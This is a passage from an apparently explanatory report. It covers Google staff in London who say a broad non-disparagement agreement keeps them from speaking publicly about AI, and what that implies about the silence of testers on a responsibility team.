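Employees could tell the public some of this, but many in London believe they are not allowed to. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reported in November 2026 that they were frustrated with agreements restricting their public statements. 24tv.ua's *Працівники Google кажуть, що їм заборонили розповідати правду про ШІ*, which relays the Washington Post's account, describes a broad non-disparagement agreement that many employees signed when they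 were hired. Dozens of employees attended a discussion about it. It is unclear whether Google would enforce the agreement or whether a court would allow that, but one employee thought its purpose was to frighten people. If testers in the responsibility team have signed the same terms, their lack of public complaints since September is weak evidence that the move has gone well.
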